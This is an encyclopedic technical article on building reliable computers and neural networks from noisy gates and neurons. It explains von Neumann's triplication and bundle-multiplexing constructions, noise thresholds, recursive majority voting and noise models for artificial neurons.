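# Reliable computation from unreliable gates and neurons: von Neumann's threshold and its extension to neural networks

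## Noisy gates, noisy neurons and what counts as reliable

Reliable computation from unreliable components is a problem in theoretical computer science about how to use parts that each sometimes give a wrong answer to build a machine that almost always gives the right one. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, gave the problem its modern form and showed that it can be solved if the parts fail rarely enough. His parts were logic gates, the elements of digital circuits, and most of the theory is still about gates. A newer branch studies the same problem for neurons, biological or artificial.

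Engineers largely set aside the question of how to compute reliably with unreliable parts once digital hardware became almost free of errors. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, attribute its return to AI's energy consumption. The energy needed to switch a gate grows with the square of the voltage, and commercial chips run at a high voltage to suppress differences between their gates. A computer that tolerated errors could use much less energy. The brain already does something similar, with noisy neurons and little energy.

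### Gates, formulas and circuits

A Boolean value is either 0 or 1, and a Boolean function turns one or more such values into a single one. A gate is a component that computes a fixed Boolean function of its inputs. Its fan-in is the number of inputs that it reads. The NAND gate ("not and") has fan-in two and outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1:

| x | y | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
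| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The majority gate, here with fan-in three, outputs whichever value at least two of its inputs share:

| x | y | z | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

NAND gates alone can build every Boolean function. Feeding the same value to both inputs gives NOT, since NAND(x, x) is 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1. A NAND followed by a NOT gives AND. NAND(NOT x, NOT y) gives OR, since it is 0 only when x and y are both 0. These three operations can build any truth table. Each row whose output is 1 gets an AND that is 1 on that row only, with the inputs that are 0 there negated, and OR then joins the ANDs. For example, the exclusive-or of x and y, which is 1 when the two differ, has two such rows and becomes (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y).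 This method can use many more gates than necessary, because a function of n inputs can have up to 2ⁿ such rows.

Majority gates can do nearly as much. A majority gate becomes AND when one input is held at 0, and OR when that input is held at 1. But no circuit of majority gates can compute NOT, because raising an input from 0 to 1 never lowers the output. Von Neumann solved this by carrying each value on two wires, exactly one of which is on at any time. Swapping the wires then negates the value, and majority gates can perform the rest of the computation.

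Gates combine into two kinds of network. In a circuit, which has no feedback, one gate's output may feed several other gates. In a formula, each gate's output goes to only one place, so the network is a tree with the inputs at the leaves and the final gate at the root. The same input may appear at any number of leaves. For example, a circuit can compute exclusive-or with four NAND gates. It computes a = NAND(x, y), then NAND(x, a) and NAND(y, a), then the NAND of those two results. Since a goes to two places, a formula on the same plan has to compute it twice and needs five gates.

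In return, error probabilities are easier to calculate for formulas. If the gate that computes a fails in the circuit, the error travels down both branches, and both inputs of the last gate can be wrong together. In the formula, the two copies of a fail independently. For any given input, the signals arriving at a gate are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply. This is largely why the known exact limits are for formulas.

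### What noise does to a long computation

The standard noise model is also von Neumann's. Each gate computes its function and then flips the result with failure probability ε, independently of every other gate and of its own past. Only values of ε below one half matter, since a gate that is wrong more often than right can be used as a gate for the opposite function, and at exactly one half the output is random. The model assumes perfect wires, without loss of generality, because a fault on a wire can be counted as a fault of the gate that drives it. Von Neumann thought it a good deal more realistic to let failures depend on one another and on the state of the network, but he assumed independence for simplicity. The model also leaves out gates that are permanently broken. It covers occasional errors by gates that mostly work, which hardware engineers call soft errors, as Unger (2007) notes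 in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*.

If 1,000 gates each fail independently with a probability of 1%, an average of ten fail in every run, and the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A run with failures can still give the right answer, because some errors do no harm. For example, a NAND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 1 whatever arrives on the other. But in a chain of gates that each pass on the bit they receive, every failure flips the bit, so the final bit is right only when an even number of gates fail. If each gate fails with probability ε, the probability of this after s gates is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. At 1% noise, that is 91% after ten gates and 57% after a hundred, and after a thousand it exceeds one half by less than a billionth. Von Neumann worked this out for a memory element that feeds its output back to itself, and he called the outcome "irrelevancy",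 meaning that the output no longer has anything to do with the input.

*Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986) gives a crude bound for networks in general. If each gate fails with probability ε, a network of L gates fails with probability at most Lε. For a thousand gates that each fail once in a million uses, the bound is 0.1%. With 1% noise it is 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Better gates allow longer computations before this happens, but for any fixed ε, the bound becomes uninformative once the computation is long enough.

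At very low voltages, manufacturing variations leave many of a chip's gates permanently unable to restore a weak signal. McCourt, Fiete and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic*, simulated adders and multipliers made of NAND gates and found that they work even with many more gates than one divided by the gate failure probability. Circuits of that size would almost never work if a single defective gate always ruined the result. They can work because a physical gate not only computes its function but also pushes a weakened voltage back towards the level for 0 or 1. At low voltage, a defective gate lets the signal weaken only a little further, and a working gate downstream restores it. At the lowest voltage in the study, it took a cluster of about eight defective gates to produce a wrong answer. Random flips are harder to correct. A flipped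 bit has the same full-strength signal as a correct one, so a later gate can detect the error only by comparing the bit with something else.

### Error correction and fault tolerance

A repetition code carries several copies of a value and takes their majority. If three copies of a bit are each wrong independently with probability 5% and the majority gate is faultless, the vote is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.7% of the time. Communications engineers usually mean this by error correction, where the channel is noisy but the receiver works perfectly. If the majority gate itself fails 1% of the time, the vote is wrong about 1.7% of the time, and any gate added to check the vote can fail too. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes error correction, which repairs a damaged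 state with noiseless components, from fault-tolerant computation, in which every component is faulty.

Let N be the number of gates that a computation would take if gates were perfect, and δ the probability of error that one will accept in the answer. A given kind of gate allows fault-tolerant computation if there is a fixed noise level ε₀ above zero such that, for every ε below ε₀, every N-gate computation and every δ above zero, some network of noisy gates does the same computation with error probability at most δ, using on the order of N · logᵇ(N/δ) gates, where b is a constant. The largest such ε₀ is the threshold. It depends on the type of gate, the noise model and the construction, so a threshold figure means little unless all three are stated. For example, the 8.856% that Evans and Pippenger proved in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* is for formulas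 of two-input NAND gates.

Because ε₀ must not depend on N, the definition can't be met by using better gates for longer computations. If it could, Pippenger's bound Lε would be enough to prove reliability. The error must also stay below δ on every input, not just on average, as Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) specify in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*.

Von Neumann argued that computing reliably with noisy gates multiplies the size of a circuit by a factor of order log(N/δ), where N is the original number of gates and δ is the target error. According to Tan and colleagues, Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made the argument rigorous. For a million gates and a target error of one in a million, the natural logarithm of N/δ is about 28. Tightening the target to one in a trillion raises it to about 41, so reducing the error a million-fold takes roughly half as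 many gates again. A scheme whose size grew as a power of 1/δ would not qualify as reliable computation in this sense. Dobrushin and Ortyukov also found functions for which the logarithmic factor is unavoidable, although Pippenger showed that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions.

### The last gate

"Every δ above zero" cannot hold literally for an answer on a single wire, because the gate driving that wire flips its result with probability ε, however reliable its inputs are. If the result before the flip is wrong with probability a, the output is wrong with probability a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a, which is never less than ε. With gates that fail 1% of the time, for example, the error on a single output wire is at least 1%, regardless of how much redundancy the network has upstream.

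One response is to keep the single wire and accept a bounded error: the answer may be wrong with some fixed probability below one half, provided the same figure holds however large the computation becomes. Pippenger, Unger, and Evans and Pippenger all use this criterion. It gives up less reliability than it seems to, because if a network errs 10% of the time, running it fifteen times and reliably taking the majority gives a wrong result only about once in 30,000 tries.

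Von Neumann preferred to read the answer from a bundle of wires that all carry the same bit, counting it as 1 when nearly all the wires are on and as 0 when nearly none are. Each wire still has the noise of its own last gate, but a misreading requires a large share of the wires to be wrong at once, and adding enough wires makes that arbitrarily improbable. Under either convention, the final count happens outside the noisy network. Numbers obtained under one convention do not apply under the other, and Evans and Pippenger caution that their results for NAND gates are not strictly comparable with von Neumann's.

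### Neurons and four ways for them to be noisy

Von Neumann called his gates neurons but attached little biology to the word. He said such a neuron "might equally well have been called an electrical relay". The artificial neurons in today's neural networks are more general. Each neuron multiplies each input xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds up the products, often with a constant, to get the pre-activation z. It then applies an output function f and passes on f(z). If f is a step function, the output is 1 when z reaches a set level, the firing threshold, and 0 otherwise. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

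The gates above are special cases of step neurons. Three weights of 1 and a firing threshold of 1.5 make a majority gate. Two weights of −1 and a firing threshold of −1.5 make a NAND gate, since the pre-activation can be 0, −1 or −2 and only −2 is below the threshold. Unlike these gates, a neuron can have thousands of inputs, and a ReLU neuron outputs a continuous value, so its error can be small or large.

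The literature uses four main models of a noisy neuron. In the table, ξ is a small random number drawn anew on each use, usually from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

| Noise model | What the neuron passes on |
|---|---|
| Flipped output | 1 − f(z) with probability ε, otherwise f(z) |
| Noise on the pre-activation | f(z + ξ) |
| Analog noise on the output | f(z) + ξ |
| Missing signal | 0 with probability p, otherwise f(z) |

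Flipped outputs make sense for step neurons, and there they are simply the gate model under another name.

Noise on the pre-activation affects a step neuron's output only when it carries z across the firing threshold. In the NAND neuron above, the nearest pre-activations lie half a unit from the threshold, so a disturbance smaller than one half does not change its output. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) proves that the same margin protects entire networks with integer pre-activations. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it will sometimes exceed the margin. With σ = 0.25, the NAND neuron errs about 2.3% of the time when both inputs are 1, but only about once in a billion uses when both are 0, because the pre-activation then lies 1.5 units from the threshold. This neuron's failure probability therefore depends on its input, unlike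 that of a standard noisy gate.

Analog noise on the output is harder to handle because it is always present. A majority vote over three copies of a bit usually works because at least two are correct, but three copies of a continuous value are all slightly off. Where the noise enters affects accuracy even in ordinary trained networks. In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) added noise before or after the output function in networks that classify handwritten digits, and accuracy was consistently higher when the noise came before. Their output function was a sigmoid, a smoothed step that is nearly flat at both ends, where a disturbance in z barely changes f(z).

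The last model, the missing signal, represents synaptic failure, in which a signal is lost on its way from one neuron to another. Its errors go in only one direction, so a neuron whose correct output is 0 is never wrong. In the simpler of the two versions that Zlokapa and colleagues use, a ReLU's whole output vanishes with probability p, as in the table. In their general theorem, each connection into a neuron fails separately, so the neuron may lose only some of its inputs. Engineers can also design hardware to fail like this. The chip that McCourt and colleagues emulated for their language models checks its arithmetic after every four products in a sum and discards those four if the check fails, which turns an error of any size into a few missing terms.

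## Von Neumann's triplicated networks

### The Caltech lectures

Von Neumann presented his answer in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952. R. S. Pierce took notes, von Neumann revised them, and the text appeared in 1956 in the collection *Automata Studies*. In the introduction, von Neumann calls his treatment of error unsatisfactory and hopes for a theory of error modelled on thermodynamics, as information theory already was. He also thanks the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann for discussions at the University of Illinois in 1951.

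In an interview recorded in 1997, Web of Stories' *Trying to make a reliable computer out of unreliable parts*, Gell-Mann recalled that he and Brueckner had been looking for a way to build a computer from very bad vacuum tubes. Their idea was to do each operation three times, take a majority vote, and repeat this again and again. Von Neumann worked with them as a paid consultant for a day or so and impressed Gell-Mann by solving the cubic equation for the majority vote in his head. Gell-Mann thought von Neumann's later lectures credited the pair with the majority vote but not with the general idea. Von Neumann never specified what they had contributed, so the claim depends on Gell-Mann's memory 46 years later.

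### One vote by a faulty gate

Von Neumann's first scheme uses three-input majority gates to count votes, but these gates can also fail, with probability ε. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this to the old question of who will watch the watchman.

The first thing to work out is how much a single unreliable vote helps. Suppose that three copies of a signal are each wrong with probability η, independently. The majority of them is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are, which has probability 3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³. The voting gate's output is then wrong in two cases: the majority is wrong and the gate works, or the majority is right and the gate flips it. Adding the two gives the new error

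η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

We write f(η) for the right-hand side. With gates that fail 8% of the time, a vote over copies that are each wrong 30% of the time is wrong 26.1% of the time. But if the copies are each wrong only 5% of the time, the vote is wrong 8.6% of the time, because the voting gate's own failures add more error than the vote removes.

Between these cases lies an error level that a vote leaves unchanged. Such fixed points are the solutions of f(η) = η. One of them is always ½, since a vote over random copies is random. Dividing out that solution leaves the quadratic (1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0, whose roots are

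η₀ = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

and 1 − η₀. These are real and different from ½ only if ε is below 1/6. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gets this without solving for the roots, since the discriminant of the quadratic is (1 − 2ε)(1 − 6ε).

If ε is below 1/6, repeated votes move any starting error rate under ½ toward η₀. If ε is 1/6 or more, they move it toward ½, and the signal is lost. In the table, both cases start with copies that are wrong 30% of the time.

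| Rounds of voting | Error with ε = 0.08 | Error with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 13.5% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 10.8% | 44.3% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 48.1% |

Each round needs three independent results from the round before, so ten rounds use 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies of the original signal.

When the copies are only slightly better than random, a faultless vote over three of them multiplies their margin over ½ by 3/2. The voting gate's own noise, with error probability ε, then multiplies the margin by 1 − 2ε. The margin grows only if the product of these factors exceeds 1, which is why ε must be below 1/6. Gell-Mann recalled assuming units that were right barely more than half the time. This can work if the voting gates are much better than the units. With faultless votes, an error rate of 49% falls to 48.5% after one round and keeps falling.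 If the voting gates were also wrong 49% of the time, each round would reduce the margin to 3% of its previous size.

When ε is small, η₀ is approximately ε + 3ε². Nearly all of the remaining error is then the last voting gate's own.

### Gates whose inputs disagree

The calculation so far assumes that the three inputs should all carry the same value. That holds for a restoring step, but a gate used for computation usually has inputs that differ. For example, a majority gate with one input held at 0 computes the AND of the other two, x and y. If x is 1 and y is 0, the inputs should be 1, 0 and 0, and the output should be 0. A single error on y changes the inputs to 1, 1 and 0, and the gate outputs 1. The majority vote can't correct this error because the other inputs are not copies of y.

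For such gates, von Neumann added up the probabilities of everything that could go wrong. If each input is wrong with probability at most η, the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η. This bound is always more than η, so each computing step can make errors more likely. If the gates fail once in a thousand uses and the initial inputs are correct, the bound is 0.1% after one level of gates, 0.4% after two, 1.3% after three and more than 36% after six.

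This is why von Neumann treated ε < 1/6 as a necessary condition only. If ε is 1/6 or more, votes of this kind cannot improve a signal even when all the inputs should agree. If ε is below 1/6, votes can repair some damage, but it remains to be shown that they can repair what the computing gates do. (Later work proved that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas of three-input gates.)

### The inductive construction

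Von Neumann's proof protects a network one level at a time. The depth of a network is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Suppose that we already know how to protect every network that is one level shallower than the one we want, so that each of its outputs is wrong with probability at most η₁. The next level takes three steps:

1. Remove the last layer of gates from the network and build three separate copies of the protected version of what remains.
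2. For each signal that the removed gates need, take a majority vote over the three copies. Each vote is wrong with probability at most f(η₁).
3. Put the last layer of gates back and feed it the voted signals. Each of its outputs is wrong with probability at most ε + 3f(η₁).

If ε + 3f(η₁) ≤ η₁, the deeper network meets the same standard as the shallower one, so the construction can continue to any depth. It starts from a network with no gates, whose outputs are its inputs and therefore correct.

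The proof requires the inputs to each vote to fail independently, and they do because the three copies share no gates. The inputs to a computing gate may not fail independently, since two of them may depend on the same faulty gate. But the bound ε + 3f(η₁) is a sum, so it holds whether or not the errors are independent. The proof therefore covers circuits as well as formulas.

Written out, the condition is

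4ε + 3(1 − 2ε)(3η₁² − 2η₁³) ≤ η₁.

Dropping the smallest terms leaves 4ε + 9η₁² ≤ η₁, which has a solution only if ε is at most 1/144, or 0.69%. The full cubic gives von Neumann's figure of 0.73%, at which point η₁ is 6%. So 0.0073 is the threshold for three-input majority gates with independent flips when one vote precedes each computing step. For smaller ε, the error settles at about 4ε + 144ε². (The lectures print 152 instead of 144, apparently a slip.)

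In von Neumann's example, keeping the output error within 2% requires gates that fail at most 0.41% of the time. If three copies are each wrong 2% of the time, at least two are wrong 0.118% of the time. The voting gate's own noise raises this to 0.527%. A computing gate reads three voted signals, which contribute at most 1.582%, and adds its own 0.41%. The total is at most 1.99%, just within the limit. Failures in the last four gates, the three that vote and the one that computes, account for 1.64 percentage points of this, and errors in the copies add about a third of a point.

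At ε = 1%, the same calculation gives a bound that keeps rising, from 4% after the first level to 5.4% after the second and 6.5% after the third, and it passes 50% at the tenth. This does not prove that the network fails, because the bound assumes the worst case at every gate.

Von Neumann did not consider 0.0073 an absolute limit and noted that more votes per step would raise it. Pippenger later calculated the effect of more votes for formulas of minority gates, which output the opposite of the majority. With one vote per computing step, his version tolerates gate noise of up to about 1.6%. With as many votes as necessary, it tolerates up to about 9.5%, though the number needed grows without limit as the noise approaches that figure. His noise model is harsher than von Neumann's because it excludes the chance that a faulty gate accidentally turns a wrong value into a right one. Under that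 assumption, votes help only when ε is below 1/9 instead of 1/6. His estimate for computing gates is tighter, however, because it includes only two input errors, while von Neumann's sum has three. Two of the three correct input values always agree, and if those two signals arrive correctly, the third doesn't affect the output.

### What the triplication costs

The last gate appears only once, but everything that feeds into it appears three times. Each copy contains three copies of everything further back, and so on, so a gate k levels before the output appears 3ᵏ times. A network of depth μ therefore grows by a factor of about 3^μ. For a depth of 160, which von Neumann considered unremarkable for an ordinary calculation, the factor is about 2 × 10⁷⁶. He compared this with the supposed number of electrons in the universe and called the procedure impractical.

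Shannon listed two shortcomings of the method. It cannot reduce the output error below a level set by the gates, and the number of components grows exponentially. He described this growth as exponential in the number of components in the original machine, but that is true only of long, thin networks, because von Neumann's factor depends on depth. A balanced tree of a million two-input gates is only 20 levels deep, but the factor is still 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so the method is impractical even for shallow networks. The growth also exceeds the limit in the definition of fault-tolerant computation, which allows the size to grow only by a power of a logarithm.

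A single round of triplication needs much less hardware than repeated rounds, and engineers use it under the name triple-modular redundancy. Lyons, who traced the idea to von Neumann, warned that it can reduce reliability if the original system is unreliable. In the majority map too, voting over copies that are each wrong more than half the time increases the error, even with a faultless voting gate.

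### Gates built from gates

The exponential growth occurs because each vote turns three copies into one, and the next level has to repeat the whole calculation behind that copy to get three again. The modern version carries every bit on three wires throughout. Several gates compute on the copies in parallel, and three separate votes then produce three new copies for the next step. This multiplies the number of gates by a constant that does not depend on the depth of the network.

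With only one such layer of protection, two failures close together can still corrupt a bit, and in a long computation this will eventually happen. To make this less likely, we treat the whole assembly of gates and votes as a new, more reliable gate and apply the same construction again, which coding theorists call concatenation.

Zlokapa and colleagues describe the general step. A level-0 gate is a single physical gate, and at level ℓ each bit is a bundle of 3^ℓ wires. To build a level-(ℓ + 1) gate, one divides each input bundle into three bundles of 3^ℓ wires and feeds these to level-ℓ gates in parallel, which gives nine output bundles. These go in groups of three to three majority votes, each built from level-ℓ gates, and the three results together form the new output bundle. If the basic component is a NAND gate, for example, each majority vote is a small network of level-ℓ NAND gates.

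The recursive version solves Shannon's watchman problem because the votes at each level use gates that the previous levels have already made more reliable. In von Neumann's construction, every vote uses a bare gate with noise ε, however deep the network is. In the majority map of the recursive version, ε shrinks from level to level, and the floor η₀ falls with it. This makes the value represented by the whole bundle more reliable, but not the individual wires.

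### How the votes are wired

Zlokapa and colleagues point out that not every way of sorting the nine bundles into groups gives a threshold above zero. Call the three parts of an input bundle A, B and C, and suppose that A is wrong. The three outputs computed from A will then usually be wrong too. If all three go to the same vote, that vote returns the wrong value and the other two votes return the right one. One third of the new bundle is then wrong, as before, so the votes have not reduced the error. If a later fault spoils a second part, the majority is wrong. But if each vote receives one output from A, one from B and one from C, it has only one wrong input and returns the right value.

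The same rule applies when the bits only need to be stored. Balasubramanian, Davydova and Lake (2024), in *A local automaton for the 2D toric code*, describe a memory by Tsirelson that works on a line of bits with recursive majority votes. Their example is a stored 0 whose nine copies read 000 101 000:

| Step | State of the nine bits |
|---|---|
| Damaged copies | 000 101 000 |
| Vote within each block | 000 111 000 |
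| Move one bit from each block into every new block | 010 010 010 |
| Vote within each block again | 000 000 000 |

The first vote makes the errors slightly worse, because two of the three bits in the middle block were wrong and the vote flips the third to match them. Without the exchange of bits, repeated votes within the middle block would leave it at 111. The exchange spreads the errors out so that each block has only one. In this memory, the votes and exchanges are themselves noisy, and the same procedure repeats on ever larger blocks.

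A recursive vote can fail with fewer wrong wires than a single vote over all the wires. If nine copies of a 0 read 110 110 000, five are correct, but the first two blocks each have a majority of 1s, so the overall result is 1. In general, as few as 2^ℓ wrong wires out of 3^ℓ can make a recursive vote wrong, or 4 of 9 at level two and 8 of 27 at level three. The advantage of recursive voting is that small gates can carry out every step.

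### Why the error falls ever faster

The minimum number of wrong wires needed to make the result wrong doubles with each level, and the probability of that many independent faults falls. With faultless votes, the error is easy to bound. The lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) start from copies that are each wrong with probability p. One vote over three copies is then wrong with probability less than 3p². Three times the error is therefore less than (3p)², and each further level squares this bound again. After k levels the error is below ⅓(3p)^(2ᵏ). If p is 1%, the error is below 0.03% after one level, below 3 in 10 million after two and below 3 in 10 trillion after three.

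Faulty votes change the constant in the failure probability, but it still scales with the square of the error probability. In *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, a computation with several copies of each neuron likewise fails only when two wrong copies occur together, which makes failure "an event of second order" in the probability of a flip.

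Boykin and Roychowdhury, in *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic*, calculated the constant for reversible gates, which have as many outputs as inputs and lose no information. In their model, a three-bit gate fails with probability g, randomizing all three of its bits. Each protected bit is stored as three bits, and nine operations act on it in each step, three to compute and six to correct errors. They arranged these operations so that any single failure leaves at most one wrong bit for each vote. A protected bit can therefore go wrong only if at least two of the nine operations fail. The nine operations form 36 pairs, so the probability of this is at most 36g². Since a gate acts on three protected bits, its total error probability at the next level is at most 108g².

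Each level squares the product of 108 and the error. If g is below 1/108 (about 0.93%), the error therefore falls towards zero as levels are added. This threshold applies when resetting a bit to 0 is much more reliable than the gates. If resets are as noisy as the gates, eleven operations count instead of nine, and the threshold drops to 1/165. The figures below are for gates with an error rate one tenth of the 1/108 threshold.

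| Levels | Error per protected gate, at most | Physical gates per protected gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 1 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 21 |
| 2 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 441 |
| 3 | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9,261 |
| 4 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 194,481 |

Boykin and Roychowdhury consider two levels sufficient for a computation of a million gates, because the average number of errors is then 0.93, just below one. A third level reduces the chance of any error to less than one in ten thousand, but requires 9,261 physical gates for each original one. This factor does not depend on the network's depth, whereas von Neumann's first construction needs a factor of 10⁷⁶ for a million-gate network with a depth of 160.

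Close to the threshold, the construction no longer saves gates. If g is 90% of 1/108, the first level reduces the error bound by only a tenth. Reducing it roughly 800-fold takes six levels, which use about 86 million physical gates for each original one. Above the threshold, each level adds gates and increases the bound.

Each level squares the error, so for any fixed g below the threshold, the number of levels needed grows extremely slowly with the length of the computation. Boykin and Roychowdhury calculate that a computation of T gates needs on the order of T(log T)^4.75 noisy gates, including noisy resets. This meets the definition of fault-tolerant computation, unlike von Neumann's first construction. Von Neumann's other scheme, which uses large bundles of wires, needs only on the order of T log T.

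Codes used in communications protect many bits together in one block, which takes far fewer extra bits than repetition. But a computer has to operate on the bits while they are protected, and repetition makes this easy because each bit has its own block and a gate can act on the copies one by one. Krishna and Zémor (2025), in *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits*, proved that linear codes cannot entirely avoid this tradeoff. They considered the CNOT gate, which flips one bit if another is 1, acting on chosen bits within a block. No family of linear codes can apply this gate in a fixed number of time steps while also keeping the number of physical bits per protected bit constant and tolerating more and more errors as the blocks grow.

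## Von Neumann's bundles of wires

Von Neumann's second construction, which he called multiplexing, replaces every wire of the original network with a bundle of N wires that are all meant to carry the same bit. A bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on and as 0 if at most 7% are on. Anything in between is a malfunction. The number of extra gates per original gate depends on N and not directly on the depth of the network, so multiplexing avoids the exponential growth in the number of gates that triplication requires.

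### Computing and restoring

To compute the NAND of two bundles, N gates work in parallel, each taking one wire from each bundle as input. Suppose a fraction ξ of the wires in one bundle and η in the other are on, and the wires with wrong values are at random positions. Then a fraction of about ξη of the gates receive two 1s and output 0, so about 1 − ξη of the output wires are on.

This stage can add up the errors of its inputs. For example, two bundles of five wires that should both be 1 might carry 11110 and 01111. The output should be all 0s, but it is 10001, with two wrong wires where each input had one. In large bundles, two inputs at the 93% limit give an output with 1 − 0.93² = 13.5% of its wires on. That is in the forbidden zone, so a restoring step has to follow.

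The restoring step also uses NAND gates. Each wire of the bundle splits in two, and N gates each read two of the resulting 2N branches. If a fraction α of the wires are on, a fraction 1 − α² of the gates output 1. This inverts the bundle, so a second layer of gates inverts it back, and the fraction becomes

1 − (1 − α²)² = 2α² − α⁴.

In the example, 13.5% becomes 98.2% after the first layer and 3.6% after the second, which is a clear 0 again. Repeated restoring steps move any fraction below a dividing point of (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, towards 0 and any fraction above it towards 1. A bundle with half its wires on therefore drifts towards 0. With majority gates, the dividing point would be exactly one half.

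### Where 0.0107 comes from

So far we have assumed perfect gates. If each gate instead flips its output with probability ε, a layer that should turn on a fraction x of its wires turns on a fraction ε + (1 − 2ε)x on average. The table shows how two inputs at the 93% limit change through the three layers of gates.

| Average share of wires on | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5% | ε = 1.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the computing stage | 13.5% | 13.9% | 14.3% |
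| After the first restoring layer | 98.2% | 97.6% | 96.9% |
| After the second restoring layer | 3.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |

At ε = 0.0107, the average output equals the 7% limit. A larger bundle reduces the random scatter around the average but doesn't change the average, so at or above this noise level the risk of malfunction stays above a fixed value for every N. Von Neumann chose 7% because it tolerates the most noise. With a limit of 5% or 10%, the same calculation gives a maximum gate failure rate slightly below 1%.

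The threshold of 0.0107 is for two-input NAND gates whose outputs flip independently, with one two-layer restoring step after each computing stage. It is conservative even for that construction, because it is derived with the same error margin for 0s and 1s, although the restoring step affects them differently. If up to 6% of the wires may be wrong in a 0-bundle and up to 4% in a 1-bundle, the same formulas show that large bundles stay within these limits at ε = 1.5%.

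### Why the wires need shuffling

In the restoring step, each gate has to read branches of two different wires. If it read two branches of the same wire, it would invert that wire, and the second layer would invert it back with all its errors. Errors on the two wires should also be independent. Von Neumann therefore put a "black box" that permutes the wires in a complicated way before each restoring layer.

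Von Neumann showed what can go wrong without shuffling in a network that feeds its output back to its input. A single NAND gate with both inputs connected to its own output alternates between on and off, and it stores one bit in whether it is on at even or odd times. A failure reverses this pattern until the next failure. Without shuffling, a bundle of N such gates is N separate memories, each of which keeps its own errors. If each gate fails with probability ε = 0.5% at each step, only about 68% of them would still be correct after 100 steps. With ideal shuffling, the share of wires that are on would keep alternating between about 99.5% and 1.5%.

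A shuffle also makes the output less variable than independent random choices would, because it preserves the exact number of wires that are on. PRISM's *NAND Multiplexing*, a case study for a program that calculates probabilities exactly, examined bundles of 20 to 60 wires. It found that an earlier analysis had changed the estimated reliability by replacing the permutation with random draws that could pick the same wire repeatedly. If two 20-wire bundles each have 18 wires on, the share of output wires that are on has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points with a random permutation and 9 points with a separate draw for each input. The discrepancy shrinks as the bundles grow.

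### How many wires it takes

At ε = 0.5%, the average output in the worst case is 5.2%, which is 1.8 percentage points below the limit. The output is approximately normally distributed around this average, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√N. Von Neumann estimated the 1.8-point margin at 0.062√N standard deviations, or about two for 1,000 wires and 6.2 for 10,000. The probability of a malfunction is the area of the normal distribution's tail beyond that point.

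Von Neumann's table of these probabilities does not quite agree with his own formula. Michael Godfrey's 2010 edition of the lectures prints recalculated values beside the originals:

| Wires per bundle | Malfunction probability, original | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.68 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
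| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The corrections matter little, since adding about 1,200 wires to each bundle makes a malfunction ten times less likely. To protect a computation, one first designs the network for perfect gates and counts the gate operations it performs, m. If the whole computation may fail with probability δ, each operation may malfunction with probability δ/m. Because each tenfold reduction in malfunctions takes about the same number of extra wires, the necessary N grows in proportion to log(m/δ). One then replaces every wire with N wires and every gate with 3N gates, N for computing and 2N for restoring.

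### A vacuum-tube computer and a nervous system

Von Neumann's first example is a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that each operate once every five microseconds on average. He wanted it to run for eight hours between errors. In that time the tubes perform 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, so each operation may fail with a probability of at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. This requires bundles of about 14,000 wires (14,200 with the corrected formula). At three gates per wire, the machine would need about 105 million tubes. With 25% more tubes, it would run 1,600 times longer between errors, or almost a year and a half.

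His second example is the human nervous system. He assumed 10¹³ basic units, well above the usual count of 10¹⁰ neurons, because parts of a neuron, such as the endings of its fibers, might act as separate units. He also assumed ten operations per second for each unit and one serious error in 10,000 years. This gives 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations per error, which requires an N of about 28,000.

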